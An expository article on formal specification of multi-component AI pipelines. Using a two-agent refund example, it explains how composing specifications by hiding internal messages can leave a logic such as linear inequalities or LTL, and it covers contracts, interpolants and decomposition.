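# When specification languages are not closed under composition in AI pipelines

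## What it means for a specification language to be closed under composition

A *specification language* is a fixed set of statements, called specifications, each of which permits some behaviours of a system and forbids the rest. The language is *closed under composition* if, whenever two components have specifications in it, it also contains an exact specification of the system formed by connecting them. Many useful languages lack this property, so a team can have a correct specification for each of two components when no statement in the same language describes exactly what the pair does.

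Closure matters to anyone who builds with AI agents, because such systems are often *pipelines*. Each component of a pipeline (a model, agent or tool) has its own inputs, outputs and specification, and one component's output is another's input, sometimes with feedback. Safety engineers have long known that a system's properties are distinct from those of its components. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, gave this as the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete airplanes and engines. Rushby also held that engineers can generally calculate a system's behaviour from its components and their connections. Closure concerns whether they can then write the result in the language they started with.

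### The refund pipeline

Suppose a shop handles refunds with two AI agents. An intake agent reads the customer's message and writes a case note, and a payments agent reads the note and pays the customer. People outside the pipeline see the customer's message and the payment. The case note is an *internal message*, meaning one that passes between components and that nobody outside sees. Here x is the customer's message, y is the case note and z is the payment. In the simplest version, all three are amounts of money.

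A specification amounts to a set of permitted behaviours. Lamport (1998), in *Composition*, illustrates this with a digital clock. The specification of an hour clock permits the sequence 11, 12, 1, 2 and forbids a jump from 11 to 3. A clock that shows hours and minutes meets the hour clock's specification, because every behaviour that the fuller specification permits, the simpler one permits too. Meeting a requirement is therefore logical implication. For the refund pipeline, let φ1(x, y) be true of exactly those pairs of message and note that the intake agent's specification permits, and let φ2(y, z) do the same for note and payment. The connected system permits message x together with payment z when some note could have linked them:

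there exists a y such that φ1(x, y) and φ2(y, z).

This is the *exact composed specification*. The "and" requires both agents to keep to their specifications on the same note. The "there exists a y" does the *hiding*: it describes the pipeline by its outside inputs and outputs only. Lamport's hour-and-minute clock needs the same step, since its specification uses an extra variable to track the moment when the display is halfway from 8:59 to 9:00, and no buyer of a clock wants to hear about that variable. In Lamport's words, "hiding means existential quantification". (An agent that may refuse some inputs needs a specification in two parts, a contract, which the next section covers.)

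### Preservation, closure and sufficient statements

People often run together three questions about a pipeline that can have different answers.

*Preservation* means that the whole satisfies a requirement because each component does. It can fail even when the composed specification is easy to express. Suppose a pipeline runs two agents in sequence, and each may round up by at most one cent. Each agent satisfies the requirement "the output exceeds the input by at most one cent", but the pipeline does not, because two roundings can add two cents. The exact composed specification is z ≤ x + 2, where x is the pipeline's input and z is its output, both in cents.

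*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives a subtler pair of examples, in which two processes start with output 0 and each repeatedly copies the other's output. Each process guarantees that its output is always 0 provided the other's is, and together they do keep both outputs at 0. Each also guarantees that its output eventually equals 1 provided the other's does, but together they never reach 1, because both outputs stay at 0 forever. The first guarantee holds for the combined system because a violation of "always 0" must happen at a particular instant, and neither process can be the first to violate it. This argument does not apply to the second guarantee, because there is no particular instant at which a process fails to "eventually" reach 1.

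A specification language is *closed* under composition if, for every φ1 and φ2 in the language, some statement in the language is equivalent to the exact composed specification. A single pair without such a statement shows that the language is not closed. A closed language need not express everything, and no language with finite statements could, since there are more sets of amounts than there are statements.

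The third question starts from a given requirement. A *sufficient statement* is a statement in the language that follows from the component specifications and implies the requirement. It may omit any detail that isn't needed to imply the requirement. Logicians call it an interpolant, after a theorem William Craig published in 1957. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) defines an interpolant between two formulas as a formula that follows from the first, implies the second, and uses only vocabulary that the two share, so it cannot mention the internal message.

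First-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", has sufficiency without closure. Craig's theorem guarantees an interpolant for every valid implication, but some formulas have no *uniform* interpolant, a single statement in the reduced vocabulary that serves for all requirements at once. An exact specification after hiding would have to be a uniform interpolant. Ten Cate and Comer prove that one can be missing, using a formula which states that some relation arranges all objects in a line with no first and no last member. Once the relation is hidden, the remaining content is that there are infinitely many objects. First-order logic can express "at least two objects", "at least three" and so on, and each of these follows from the formula, but no single sentence that follows from the formula without mentioning the relation implies them all. By Craig's own account, the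 1957 theorem came out of a failed attempt to prove the uniform version. Linear temporal logic, a logic for the order of events, lacks even ordinary interpolants, and the section on temporal logic uses a parity example to show why.

Closure under hiding has other names in the logic literature. *Uniform Interpolation in Distributed Knowledge Modal Logics* (2026) calls a logic "closed under forgetting" when one can always remove a symbol in this way, and proves that every such logic has uniform interpolants. Logics that have them include basic modal logic and the modal mu-calculus, according to *Computation and Size of Interpolants for Hybrid Modal Logics* (2026). That paper also proves that no algorithm can decide whether a given formula has a uniform interpolant in the hybrid logics it studies, so a designer who uses one of these logics cannot rely on a tool to check every formula.

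The components' joint guarantee is also distinct from the designer's requirement for the whole system. The guarantee follows from the component specifications, while the requirement comes from the shop, the law or the customer. Either can be impossible to express in the language. For example, a language that has only inequalities between amounts can express the joint guarantee "z = 0 or z = 2,000" for a payments agent that pays either nothing or exactly 2,000 cents. It cannot express a shop's requirement that every refund be a whole number of dollars, by the argument given below for even numbers. But the guarantee implies the requirement, so stating the guarantee is sufficient. In the next example, the requirement is easy to express but the joint guarantee is not.

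### Halving and doubling whole cents

Suppose the language consists of all Boolean combinations (using "and", "or" and "not") of linear inequalities over whole numbers of cents. An equation counts as two inequalities. The shop pays refunds in two equal instalments, so the intake agent writes half the customer's amount x in the case note as y, which gives the specification x = 2y. The payments agent pays the noted amount twice, for a total of z, which gives z = y + y. Both specifications are in the language.

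Now we hide y. Since y + y = 2y = x, the payment equals the amount claimed, and since y is a whole number, x is even. Conversely, if z = x and x is even, then the note y = x/2 links x and z. The exact composed specification is therefore "z = x and x is even".

No combination of inequalities expresses this. If one did, replacing z with x throughout would give a combination of inequalities in x alone that is true for exactly the even amounts. But an inequality in x alone, such as 3x ≤ 700, either has a constant truth value or changes it once, at a threshold. A statement contains finitely many inequalities, so beyond the largest threshold the combination's truth value stays fixed and cannot match evenness, which changes with every cent.

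A cap on refunds is of limited help. If no claim exceeds 50,000 cents, the designer can list all 25,001 cases: x = 0, or x = 2, or x = 4, and so on. No formula can be much shorter, because the truth value flips 50,000 times between 0 and the cap, and each inequality accounts for at most one flip.

The trouble comes from halving whole numbers. Haase notes in *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic* that eliminating a variable from linear inequalities over the real numbers gives linear inequalities back, by a method that dates to Fourier in 1826. If the agents could split a cent, the composed specification would be just "z = x". Closure therefore depends on which values the variables can take as well as on the language's grammar. Chistikov (2026) uses an example in *Three views on Presburger arithmetic* to show where parity enters. Some whole number y lies between whole-number bounds a and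 b exactly when a ≤ b. For 2y to lie between them, the interval must contain an even number, so eliminating y turns the coefficient 2 into a condition on remainders: either b is even and a ≤ b, or b is odd and a ≤ b − 1.

The repair is to add the predicate "k divides t" for every positive whole number k, as Mojżesz Presburger did in 1929. The composed specification can then be written as "z = x and 2 divides x". Haase describes a procedure that isolates the hidden variable in each inequality, scales the inequalities so that the variable has the same coefficient everywhere, adds the divisibility conditions that the scaling requires, and then discards the variable. The result is always a statement in the enlarged language, so that language is closed under composition.

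Chistikov explains that a set of non-negative amounts can be defined with inequalities and divisibility exactly when it is ultimately periodic, meaning that from some point on it repeats with a fixed period. This gives a quick test for what the enlarged language still cannot express. Suppose a faulty retry loop doubles a payment of one cent any number of times. The possible totals are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with gaps that keep growing, so no statement in the enlarged language defines this set. Closure therefore holds for any fixed chain of agents, but not for a loop of unlimited length.

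Adding a predicate to a closed language can break closure, so the designer has to check it again. Suppose the intake agent may write only amounts that a fraud team has approved, so that its specification becomes "x = 2y and y is approved". With the note hidden, the pipeline's specification is "x is even and half of x is approved", and the language needs a division operation to express "half of x". *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) uses this formula, with an arbitrary predicate in place of "approved", to show that whole-number arithmetic with divisibility still lacks some quantifier-free interpolants until one adds division with remainder.

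For many purposes, the shop needs none of this. If the requirement is never to over-refund (z ≤ x), then "z = x" is a sufficient statement because it follows from the two specifications, implies the requirement, and is in the original language. The requirement z ≤ x could also serve as its own sufficient statement, as could any requirement that is in the language, mentions only visible amounts, and is met by the pipeline. Finding a sufficient statement takes real work when the requirement is outside the language or uses terms of its own.

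*Craig Interpolation for Quantifier-Free Presburger Arithmetic* (Brillout, Kroening and Wahl, 2008) gives a small example of the second kind that fits the refund pipeline. Suppose another team runs a ledger that jams whenever a refund z equals 2w + 1 for some internal batch number w. The halving pipeline never jams it, but the only quantifier-free interpolant is "2 divides z", so a designer limited to inequalities has no sufficient statement here either.

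Software verifiers look for the same kind of statement between two parts of a program. Rümmer calls this an intermediate assertion. It follows from the first part and is strong enough to ensure that the second runs correctly. If claims never exceed 50,000 cents and refunds must not either, "y ≤ 25,000" is such an assertion about the case note, and each team can check its own agent against it.

### Why the trouble usually starts with hiding

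Before the case note was hidden, the original language could specify the halving pipeline as "x = 2y and z = y + y", using only "and" to join the two formulas. Abadi and Lamport base their method on this. They represent each component by a formula and the system by the conjunction of those formulas, which they summarize as "Composition is conjunction." Many logics have an "and", and their specifications compose without difficulty as long as every internal message stays in the vocabulary.

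If the specification hides nothing, an auditor who has only the messages and the payments cannot check it directly. A shop that switches to an intake agent with a different note format also has to rewrite the specification of the whole pipeline, even though nothing visible has changed.

Another option is to add "there exists" to the language, which lets it express hiding but makes checking harder. How much harder depends on whether the composed specification is assumed or has to be proved. To show that the halving pipeline never over-refunds, a checker looks for amounts x, y and z that satisfy both component specifications and break the requirement, and y is just one more unknown. To show that a replacement pipeline meets the old composed specification, the checker has to establish that for every message and payment the new pipeline permits, a suitable old-style note exists. Alternations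 of "for all" and "there exists" make arithmetic hard to check. With no limit on their number, Haase reports, the best possible deterministic algorithm takes triply exponential time in the worst case, while formulas with few alternations take much less time.

How a tool stores specifications also affects which operations are computationally demanding. In Chistikov's comparison, eliminating a hidden variable is demanding for logical formulas but easy for finite automata, where the demanding operation is negation.

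## Working out what two connected components jointly guarantee

The formula "there exists a y such that φ1(x, y) and φ2(y, z)" works as long as the payments agent accepts every case note the intake agent might write. Real agents refuse some inputs. For example, a model can read only a limited amount of text, and a payment tool may reject amounts in the wrong format. The designer therefore has to work out both which inputs the pipeline can handle and what it does with them. The calculation depends on whether the agents run in series, side by side or in a loop.

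### Serial connection when an agent can refuse its input

Suppose the intake agent summarises a customer's message of x tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) into a case note of y tokens, where y is between x/10 and x/5. The payments agent accepts notes of at most 1,000 tokens.

The formula above asks for some y with x/10 ≤ y ≤ x/5 and y ≤ 1,000. Eliminating y leaves x/10 ≤ 1,000, so the pipeline would seem to handle messages of up to 10,000 tokens. It doesn't. A message of 8,000 tokens can produce a note of anywhere between 800 and 1,600 tokens. The formula admits the message because a short enough note exists, but nothing obliges the intake agent to write that one. For the pipeline to be safe, the longest permitted note has to fit, which means x/5 ≤ 1,000, or x ≤ 5,000. (Strictly the limit is 5,004, since a note has a whole number of tokens.)

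Preoteasa, Dragomir and Tripakis (2018), in *The Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems*, give the general formula for connecting two components in series:

When the first component has specification φ1(x, y) and the second has φ2(y, z), their joint specification relates input x to output z if for every y with φ1(x, y) there exists a z′ with φ2(y, z′), and there exists a y such that φ1(x, y) and φ2(y, z).

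The part after the middle "and" is the formula from the previous section. The part before it depends only on the outside input x and restricts the pipeline to messages for which the payments agent accepts every note the intake agent may produce.

Tripakis, Lickly and colleagues (2010) justify the extra condition in *A Theory of Synchronous Relational Interfaces* by considering what happens when a team replaces a component. A new intake agent that always uses the full x/5 tokens meets the old agent's specification, because it accepts the same messages and writes only notes that the specification permits. If the shop had rated its pipeline for 10,000 tokens, installing this agent would break the pipeline for every message over about 5,000 tokens. The "for every" condition ensures that any component that meets the old specification can replace the old component.

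The "for every" condition makes no difference when the intake agent's specification fixes a single output for each input. If notes always have x/8 tokens, both formulas give a limit of 8,000. The condition is still needed when the specification only guarantees a range, even if the language model always returns the same note for the same message.

Sometimes the calculation shows that no input is safe. Preoteasa and colleagues connect a component that may output any two numbers to one that divides the first by the second and requires the second to be nonzero. The composed formula reduces to "false", so the two components are incompatible whatever the outside input. The method also works on whole *traces*, the sequences of events in a run. If every customer message eventually leads to a case note, and the payments agent needs notes to keep arriving forever, the formula requires messages to keep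 arriving forever. Preoteasa and colleagues derive this result from a request-and-response example and note that no weaker condition on the input would be enough.

A language that can hide variables and has "not" can also express "for every", because "for every y, P" means the same as "there is no y for which P fails". The language of whole-number inequalities with divisibility is therefore closed even when agents can refuse. A language without "not" may not be. One example is linear inequalities joined only by "and", over amounts of money that agents can split without limit. By Fourier's method, this language is closed as long as no agent refuses anything. Suppose, though, that the intake agent can offer a goodwill credit of y dollars on a claim of x dollars, with 0 ≤ y ≤ x and y ≤ 10 − x, and the payments agent pays credits of up to 3 dollars and refuses larger ones. The largest credit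 the intake agent may offer is the smaller of x and 10 − x, so the safe claims are those from 0 to 3 dollars and those from 7 to 10. Inequalities joined by "and" cannot describe this set, because any such statement that permits claims of 2 and 8 dollars with no credit also permits a claim of 5 dollars with no credit.

### Parallel connection and feedback

Composition is easy when two agents run side by side and exchange nothing. The composed specification is "φ1 and φ2", and Tripakis and colleagues prove that the condition about refusals can be omitted. Any language with "and" is therefore closed under this kind of connection.

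Refusals matter again when a third component reads both outputs. In an example from the same paper, applied here to the shop, one agent passes on the claimed amount x1 unchanged, and another adds a shipping estimate of between 1 and 2 dollars to the order value x2. A checker accepts the pair only if the claim does not exceed the total. The pipeline is safe when x1 ≤ x2 + 1, because the estimate may be only 1 dollar. The formula without "for every" gives the weaker condition x1 ≤ x2 + 2.

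Guarantees are harder to work out when an agent's output returns as its own input. Preoteasa and colleagues show that this feedback can't be modelled just by adding the equation "input = output" to the specification. Suppose a specification permits any output, and a component meets it by always producing an output that differs from its input. Adding the equation turns the original specification into "input = output", which is satisfiable, but turns the component's own specification into "false". A team could thus replace a component with one that meets its specification and end up with a loop that has no possible behaviour.

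Designers usually handle a feedback loop by including a delay. The output then does not depend on the current value of the input it feeds, so the designer can replace that input with the expression for the output. Suppose an adder adds each refund x to the running total u that is fed back to it, and a memory cell stores the sum and releases it one step later. If s is the stored value, which starts at 0, then replacing u with s gives s + x as the next total.

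This substitution formula covers components whose specification fixes a single output. Preoteasa and colleagues leave open a general formula for components that permit several, as nearly every specification of a language model does. Tripakis and colleagues do allow such components in a loop, provided that the contract in each round is independent of the current value of the input that is fed back. It may depend on earlier values. Agents that take turns meet this condition if each reply depends only on messages from earlier turns. When a loop has a fixed maximum number of turns, the designer can also unroll it into a serial chain, with each agent's memory as one more internal message, and use the serial formula. (Feedback causes separate trouble for secrecy requirements, which the section on information flow covers.)

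### Contracts and how they compose

A *contract* separates what a component assumes about its surroundings, A, from what it guarantees in return, G. Both are sets of behaviours. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) covers the theory of contracts at book length, and several agent frameworks in the sections on temporal logic and on probabilities use that theory.

The payments agent might assume that notes have at most 1,000 tokens and guarantee that it pays the noted amount. The composition rule needs contracts in *standard form*, where the guarantee also includes all behaviour that violates the assumption. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) explains that this is because a guarantee holds automatically whenever the assumption fails. In standard form, the payments agent's guarantee becomes "it pays the noted amount,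 or the note was too long".

An agent with this guarantee accepts long notes, but the guarantee places no limits on the result. Preoteasa and colleagues illustrate the difference with a square-root component. The specification "x ≥ 0 and y = √x" excludes negative inputs, so a designer can detect the error of connecting it to a source of −1 before anything runs. The specification "if x ≥ 0 then y = √x" allows −1 as an input and any number as the output. A contract keeps the information about which inputs are valid by recording A separately.

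For two contracts in standard form, Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) give this composition:

joint guarantee G = G1 and G2;
joint assumption A = (A1 and A2) or not (G1 and G2).

They also prove that if each component meets its own contract, the connected system meets the composed one.

The joint guarantee G combines both agents' guarantees, since each agent meets its own. The joint assumption A can be weaker than "A1 and A2", because each agent may supply part of what the other assumes. The outside world only has to ensure that both assumptions hold whenever both guarantees do, so A ∩ G must lie inside A1 ∩ A2. The weakest such A is A1 ∩ A2 plus everything outside G, which is the formula above. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) gives the same reason in terms of runs, stating that a run in the joint assumption either satisfies both assumptions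 or is excluded by the joint guarantees.

In the token example, the intake agent assumes nothing and guarantees that y is between x/10 and x/5. The composition formula produces an assumption that still mentions the note. To get a condition on the customer's message alone, the designer has to require that assumption to hold for every y and z, which again gives x ≤ 5,000. To hide the note from the guarantee, the designer has to use "there exists" instead of "for every".

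It is easy to apply the formula to contracts that are not in standard form. Suppose the designer writes the payments agent's guarantee simply as "pays the noted amount". A note of 2,000 tokens arrives, and the agent pays the wrong sum, as its contract allows. The run lies outside "G1 and G2", so the formula counts the joint assumption as met and the joint guarantee as broken, although neither agent did anything wrong. *Pacti* (2023) has a version for contracts as people usually write them:

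joint guarantee = (G1 or not A1) and (G2 or not A2);
joint assumption = (A1 and A2) or (A1 and not G1) or (A2 and not G2).

It gives the same answer as converting both contracts first. *Pacti* also points out that software cannot compute with arbitrary sets of behaviours, so it needs contracts written in a language of constraints. That language has to include "not". If it has only upper limits on amounts, joined by "and", it may be able to express A1, A2, G1 and G2 but not the joint assumption, even before anyone hides a message.

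Standard form also makes contracts harder to read. According to *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024), which uses contracts to set up tests of automated driving, this form gives up the separation of concerns. The guarantee now refers to things the component doesn't control. It seems sensible to write contracts in the ordinary way and leave the conversion to a tool.

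### Assumptions that depend on each other

When two components' contracts each assume what the other guarantees, together they can fail to guarantee either result. Suppose the intake agent guarantees accurate notes provided that the payments agent reports accurate balances, and the payments agent guarantees accurate balances provided that the notes are accurate. If the notes and balances are both wrong, neither assumption holds, so both agents have met their contracts and the composed contract permits the run.

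*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) establishes exactly when such contracts ensure a system requirement that consists of one requirement for each agent, joined by "and". The result uses a graph with an arrow from agent D to agent C whenever D is capable of behaviour that would violate C's assumption. The contracts ensure the system requirement if and only if the graph has no cycle and every agent guarantees at least what its neighbours assume about it.

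The proof that these conditions are enough works backwards from a failure. Suppose every agent meets its contract and yet some assumption fails. The agent that violated the assumption must have broken its own guarantee, since keeping it would have satisfied the neighbour. An agent can break its guarantee without breaching its contract only if one of its own assumptions failed, and another agent must have violated that assumption in turn. Since there are finitely many agents, repeating this step must eventually lead back to an agent already considered, which requires a cycle.

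The shop can remove the cycle by having the payments agent read balances from the ledger regardless of what the notes contain. It can also write one joint contract for both agents, so that neither has to assume anything about the other. But grouping agents under one contract can also create a cycle. Suppose the intake agent relies on a fraud checker and the payments agent relies on a ledger agent, with no cycle among the four. If one team specifies the intake and ledger agents together and another specifies the fraud checker and the payments agent together, each team's contract depends on the other's.

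The two processes in the previous section that keep their outputs at 0 avoid this problem because neither can be the first to deviate. Kanno and colleagues describe the general form of this approach, in which each component must keep its guarantee for one time step longer than its assumption holds. This requirement is stronger than an ordinary contract, and they know of no method that builds such components for temporal-logic requirements in general.

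### From a system requirement to duties for each agent

Designers often start with a requirement for the whole system and perhaps one component they have already bought. The *quotient* of the system contract by the known component's contract specifies the missing component. Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia report a closed formula for the quotient in *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume Guarantee Contracts*. They state that a contract for the missing component works if and only if it refines the quotient, meaning that it assumes no more and guarantees no less. The missing component may rely on whatever the system may assume and on the known component's guarantee. It must ensure the system's guarantee and satisfy the known component's assumption.

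Suppose the shop keeps its payments agent and wants to handle messages of up to 8,000 tokens. The intake agent must then write notes of at most 1,000 tokens whenever the message length x is at most 8,000. The current intake agent doesn't meet this requirement because its notes can reach x/5 tokens, which is 1,600 for an 8,000-token message. An agent whose notes never exceed x/8 tokens would meet it.

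If no component exists yet, the designer has to divide the requirement. For requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), *Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis* (2021) rewrites the formula as smaller formulas joined by "and", and separates those that share no output variables. The method is quick but can miss possible divisions.

Some requirements cannot be divided at all, and a theorem in *On projective and separable properties* (1994) identifies them. A run records the state of each agent at every step. Two runs are *projectively equivalent* if every agent goes through the same sequence of states in both, ignoring consecutive repetitions. Repetitions are ignored because agents work at different speeds, and one may pause while another moves. A property is *projective* if, whenever it holds for one run, it holds for every equivalent run, so it depends on what each agent did and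 not on the relative timing. The theorem states that the projective properties are exactly the Boolean combinations of single-agent properties that ignore repetitions. It holds for regular properties (those that a finite automaton can recognise), on finite and on infinite traces, and for properties that LTL can define. In each case the single-agent properties come from the same class as the property of the whole system.

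"No payment before the case note" fails the test. Suppose the intake agent finishes its note before the payments agent pays in one run, and after it pays in another. Each agent goes from "not done" to "done" in both runs, so the runs are equivalent. But the requirement permits only the first, so no combination of statements about what each agent does on its own can express it. The shop has to let the payments agent observe something about the note. If "note received" is an event in the payments agent's own trace, that agent can be required to pay only after receiving a note, and the message channel has to ensure that no message arrives before it is sent.

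A projective requirement can still be difficult to split into separate duties, because a Boolean combination may contain "or". For example, "Both agents use dollars or both use euros" is projective, but neither agent can ensure it alone. The designer has to either choose a currency, which is stricter than the requirement, or let the agents communicate. The restriction to regular properties also matters. "There are as many payments as notes" depends only on what each agent did, but no finite automaton can recognise it, and a Boolean combination would need a separate case for every possible number.

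*An Algorithmic Approach for Checking Closure Properties of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Peled, Wilke and Wolper, 1997) shows that an algorithm can decide whether a regular or LTL property is projective. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is no harder than checking whether an LTL formula is satisfiable, but it can still take very long for large formulas. For properties of finite traces given as a deterministic automaton, the time grows only with the square of the automaton's size. Any two equivalent finite runs are linked by a series of small changes, each of which repeats a step, removes a repeated step, or moves one agent's change of state by one step. The algorithm relies on this fact, which also helps with checks by hand, because if a requirement on finite runs is not projective, some single change turns a permitted run into a forbidden one.

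The same question arises for protocols between several agents. A designer writes the whole exchange as one global protocol, and a *projection* algorithm derives each participant's part. In *What is a Good Projection?*, Masters and Yoshida (2026) set out criteria that such an algorithm must meet to ensure that programs following their local parts keep to the global protocol without deadlock. They prove that eight published algorithms meet the criteria and that four others are incorrect, since a program can pass the checks based on them and later reach a state that no longer fits the protocol. They add that a protocol an algorithm rejects may still be achievable, and that some rejected protocols pass once the designer rewrites them in an equivalent form.

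## Checking temporal-logic specifications

"No payment before the case note" is a requirement about the order of events, and the usual language for such requirements is *linear temporal logic* (LTL). An LTL formula describes a trace step by step. It starts from plain facts about a single step, such as "note" (the intake agent writes a case note) and "pay" (the payments agent pays), and joins them with "and", "or", "not" and a few temporal operators. Agents' runs come to an end, so the version of LTL for finite traces fits them best. Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert (2022), in *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic*, give these operators their standard meaning:

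- X φ ("next"): there is a next step, and φ holds there.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds at this step or a later one.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds at this step and at all later ones.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds at this step or a later one, and φ holds at every step before that.

The shop can use them to write rules for the refund pipeline:

The formula (not pay) U note means that a note comes and no payment comes before it. G (pay → F receipt) means that every payment leads to a receipt, and G (refuse → not F pay) means that there is no payment after a refusal.

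The formula "not X true" holds only at the last step of a run, because every other step has a next one. A convenient abbreviation for it is "last".

### A hidden flag that alternates

Suppose the shop pays every refund in two instalments, and a case can contain several refunds. Each step of a run is one instalment. With each instalment the intake agent sends a note containing a flag, which means "another instalment is due". The flag is true at the first step and changes at every step after that. The payments agent may close the case only when the flag is false. Both rules are in LTL:

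intake agent: flag and G (not last → (flag ↔ X not flag));
payments agent: G (last → not flag).

The flag is an internal message, so people outside the pipeline see only a series of payments. The composed specification allows exactly those series for which some setting of the flag satisfies both agents' rules. The intake agent's rule makes the flag true at odd-numbered steps and false at even-numbered steps. The payments agent's rule makes it false at the last step, so the number of steps must be even. Any even number of steps works, because the alternating flag then satisfies both rules. The composed specification is therefore "the run has an even number of steps". Kurucz, Wolter and Zakharyaschev (2025) use an alternating variable of this kind to show that LTL lacks interpolants.

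No LTL formula expresses this specification. The *depth* of a formula is the number of temporal operators nested inside one another. Boker and colleagues show that when all steps look alike, a formula of depth n is either true of all runs longer than n steps or false of all of them.

The proof is by induction on the formula's structure. A formula of depth 0 describes only the current step, so it has the same value on every run. Combining settled values with "and", "or" or "not" gives a settled value. X φ is true of a run of i steps if φ is true of a run of i − 1 steps, so X φ settles one step later than φ. F and G are defined using U, so the only remaining case is φ U ψ. This formula holds if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next step. Once runs are long enough that φ and ψ have both settled, φ U ψ is true if ψ is true and false if both are false. If φ is true and ψ is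 false, φ U ψ has the same value on a run of i + 1 steps as on a run of i steps, so it stops changing.

The truth value of "the number of steps is even" never stops changing as the number of steps grows. The first section's argument about inequalities and even amounts has the same form, with thresholds in place of depth. Capping the number of instalments helps only a little here too. If no case has more than 50 instalments, some formula can tell even runs from odd ones, but its depth must be at least 49 because the answer still changes between 49 and 50 steps.

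### Automata that count

A finite automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can handle the instalments. It starts in "even", switches state at every step, and accepts a run that ends in "even". It counts by cycling between the two states as the same input repeats. An automaton is *counter-free* if repeating a sequence of inputs never makes it cycle through two or more states. That is, whenever reading a sequence several times leads from a state back to itself, reading it once does too.

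In the survey by Kurucz and colleagues, three conditions on a regular property are equivalent: some LTL formula expresses it, some first-order formula over the order of steps expresses it, and its minimal deterministic automaton is counter-free. These first-order formulas can use "for every step", "there is a step" and "earlier than". But to hide a flag, a formula has to use "there is a *set* of steps", where the set contains the steps at which the flag is true, and first-order logic has no such quantifier.

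LTL with hidden variables can define all the regular properties and no others. Given any automaton, a designer can use hidden variables to record its state at each step, and an LTL formula can require that the first state is the initial one, that each state follows from the one before, and that the run ends in an accepting state. Conversely, every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton, and deleting the hidden variables from its labels leaves an automaton for the visible behavior. So two components with LTL specifications can jointly produce any regular property, even one that LTL alone cannot express.

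Turn-taking is likely to cause trouble in AI pipelines. Suppose the two agents alternate, and the payments agent acts at even steps, when it may or may not pay. If the log records payments but not whose turn it was, the visible rule is "payments occur only at even steps". LTL cannot express this rule either, because each step without a payment switches the automaton between two states. This problem does not arise if the log names the agent at each step.

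Many flags can be hidden without making the specification inexpressible in LTL. Suppose the intake agent sets a flag when it sees proof of purchase and never clears it, and the payments agent pays only while the flag is set. With the flag hidden, the rule is "no payment before proof of purchase", which LTL can express. A flag that changes at most once is always safe to hide, because its whole history depends on the step at which it changes, and first-order logic can express "there is a step at which the flag changes". The same argument covers any flag with a fixed limit on its number of changes. A designer should therefore look first for flags that can switch back and forth without limit.

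### Testing whether LTL can express the result

The equivalence gives a test that a tool can run:

1. Translate the component formulas into automata, and combine them into one automaton that accepts the runs both formulas permit.
2. Delete the hidden variables from its labels. The automaton may now be nondeterministic, meaning that one input can lead to several states.
3. Make the automaton deterministic and minimise it.
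4. Work out, for each sequence of inputs, the state to which it leads from every state. Look for a sequence that takes some state round a cycle of two or more.

There are infinitely many sequences but only finitely many ways to map states to states, so step 4 ends. For the instalments, one payment swaps the two states, two payments leave them in place, and three swap them again. The automaton therefore has a counter, so LTL cannot express the result.

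In the worst case, the automaton in step 1 is exponentially larger than the formulas. Deleting variables does not enlarge it, but making it deterministic can make it exponentially larger again. Step 4 is PSPACE-complete in the size of the deterministic automaton, so it can take a very long time for large automata. If a rule has only a few states, designers can check it on paper.

A quick check by hand is also possible, based on a theorem of Pierre Wolper. Boker and colleagues state that an LTL formula of depth n cannot distinguish between two traces that differ only in how many times a block of steps is repeated between the same beginning and the same infinite ending, if the block occurs more than n times in each. A requirement is therefore outside LTL if adding one more copy of a block keeps changing whether the requirement permits the trace, however many copies there already are.

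A positive test result doesn't guarantee a usable formula. For deterministic counter-free automata on infinite traces, Boker and colleagues give a translation into LTL formulas of at most triply exponential length, and they know of no earlier bound with a fixed number of exponentials. Even when a formula exists, the automaton may be the better specification to keep.

### When a sufficient statement exists

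As with amounts of money, a shop may need only a sufficient condition, and requirements are hard to check when they have hidden terms of their own.

Suppose the accounting team requires that if its own flag q is true at the first step and alternates at every step, then q is false at the last step. The pipeline meets this requirement because its runs have even length. A sufficient statement may mention neither the pipeline's flag nor q. It must be true of every even run, since the pipeline permits all of them, and false of every odd run, since q could start true and alternate, violating the requirement. Only "the run has an even number of steps" meets both conditions, and LTL cannot express it, so LTL has no sufficient statement.

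In other cases LTL cannot express the exact specification but does have a sufficient statement. An example from Kurucz and colleagues fits the refund pipeline. Suppose every run consists of the block "note, payment, note, payment", repeated one or more times. LTL cannot express this, because the number of note-payment pairs has to be even. Suppose also that a ledger jams on runs that repeat the block "payment, note, payment, note". The following statement is true of all the pipeline's runs and of none that jam the ledger: the run starts with a note, ends with a payment, and never has two notes or two payments in a row. LTL can express it. (Here even "the first event is a note" would do.)

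Kurucz and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always decide whether a sufficient statement exists, which had been an open question for LTL. They ask whether some LTL property contains every visible run that the pipeline permits and none that the requirement forbids, and they use an earlier algorithm for separating regular properties to answer this. This algorithm collects groups of state maps (the "ways to map states to states" in step 4 above) that no LTL formula can tell apart. Each map starts in its own group, and joining sequences end to end produces further groups. For a suitable number i, the algorithm also combines i repetitions of a group with i + 1 repetitions, because LTL cannot distinguish between long repetitions. A sufficient statement exists if and only if no group contains both a map that leads to a permitted run and one that leads to a forbidden run.

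For the instalments, i is 2. Two payments leave the states in place and three swap them, so "stay" and "swap" are in the same group. "Stay" belongs to the even runs, which the pipeline permits, and "swap" belongs to the odd runs, which the accounting team's requirement forbids. The algorithm therefore correctly reports that no sufficient statement exists.

The known upper bound on the running time is 4EXPTIME, a tower of four exponentials. One exponential comes from translating formulas into automata, one from making the automata deterministic, and two from the separation algorithm. The problem is known to be PSPACE-hard, but its exact complexity is open. A designer will usually do better to guess a statement and check it, since that takes only two LTL implication checks.

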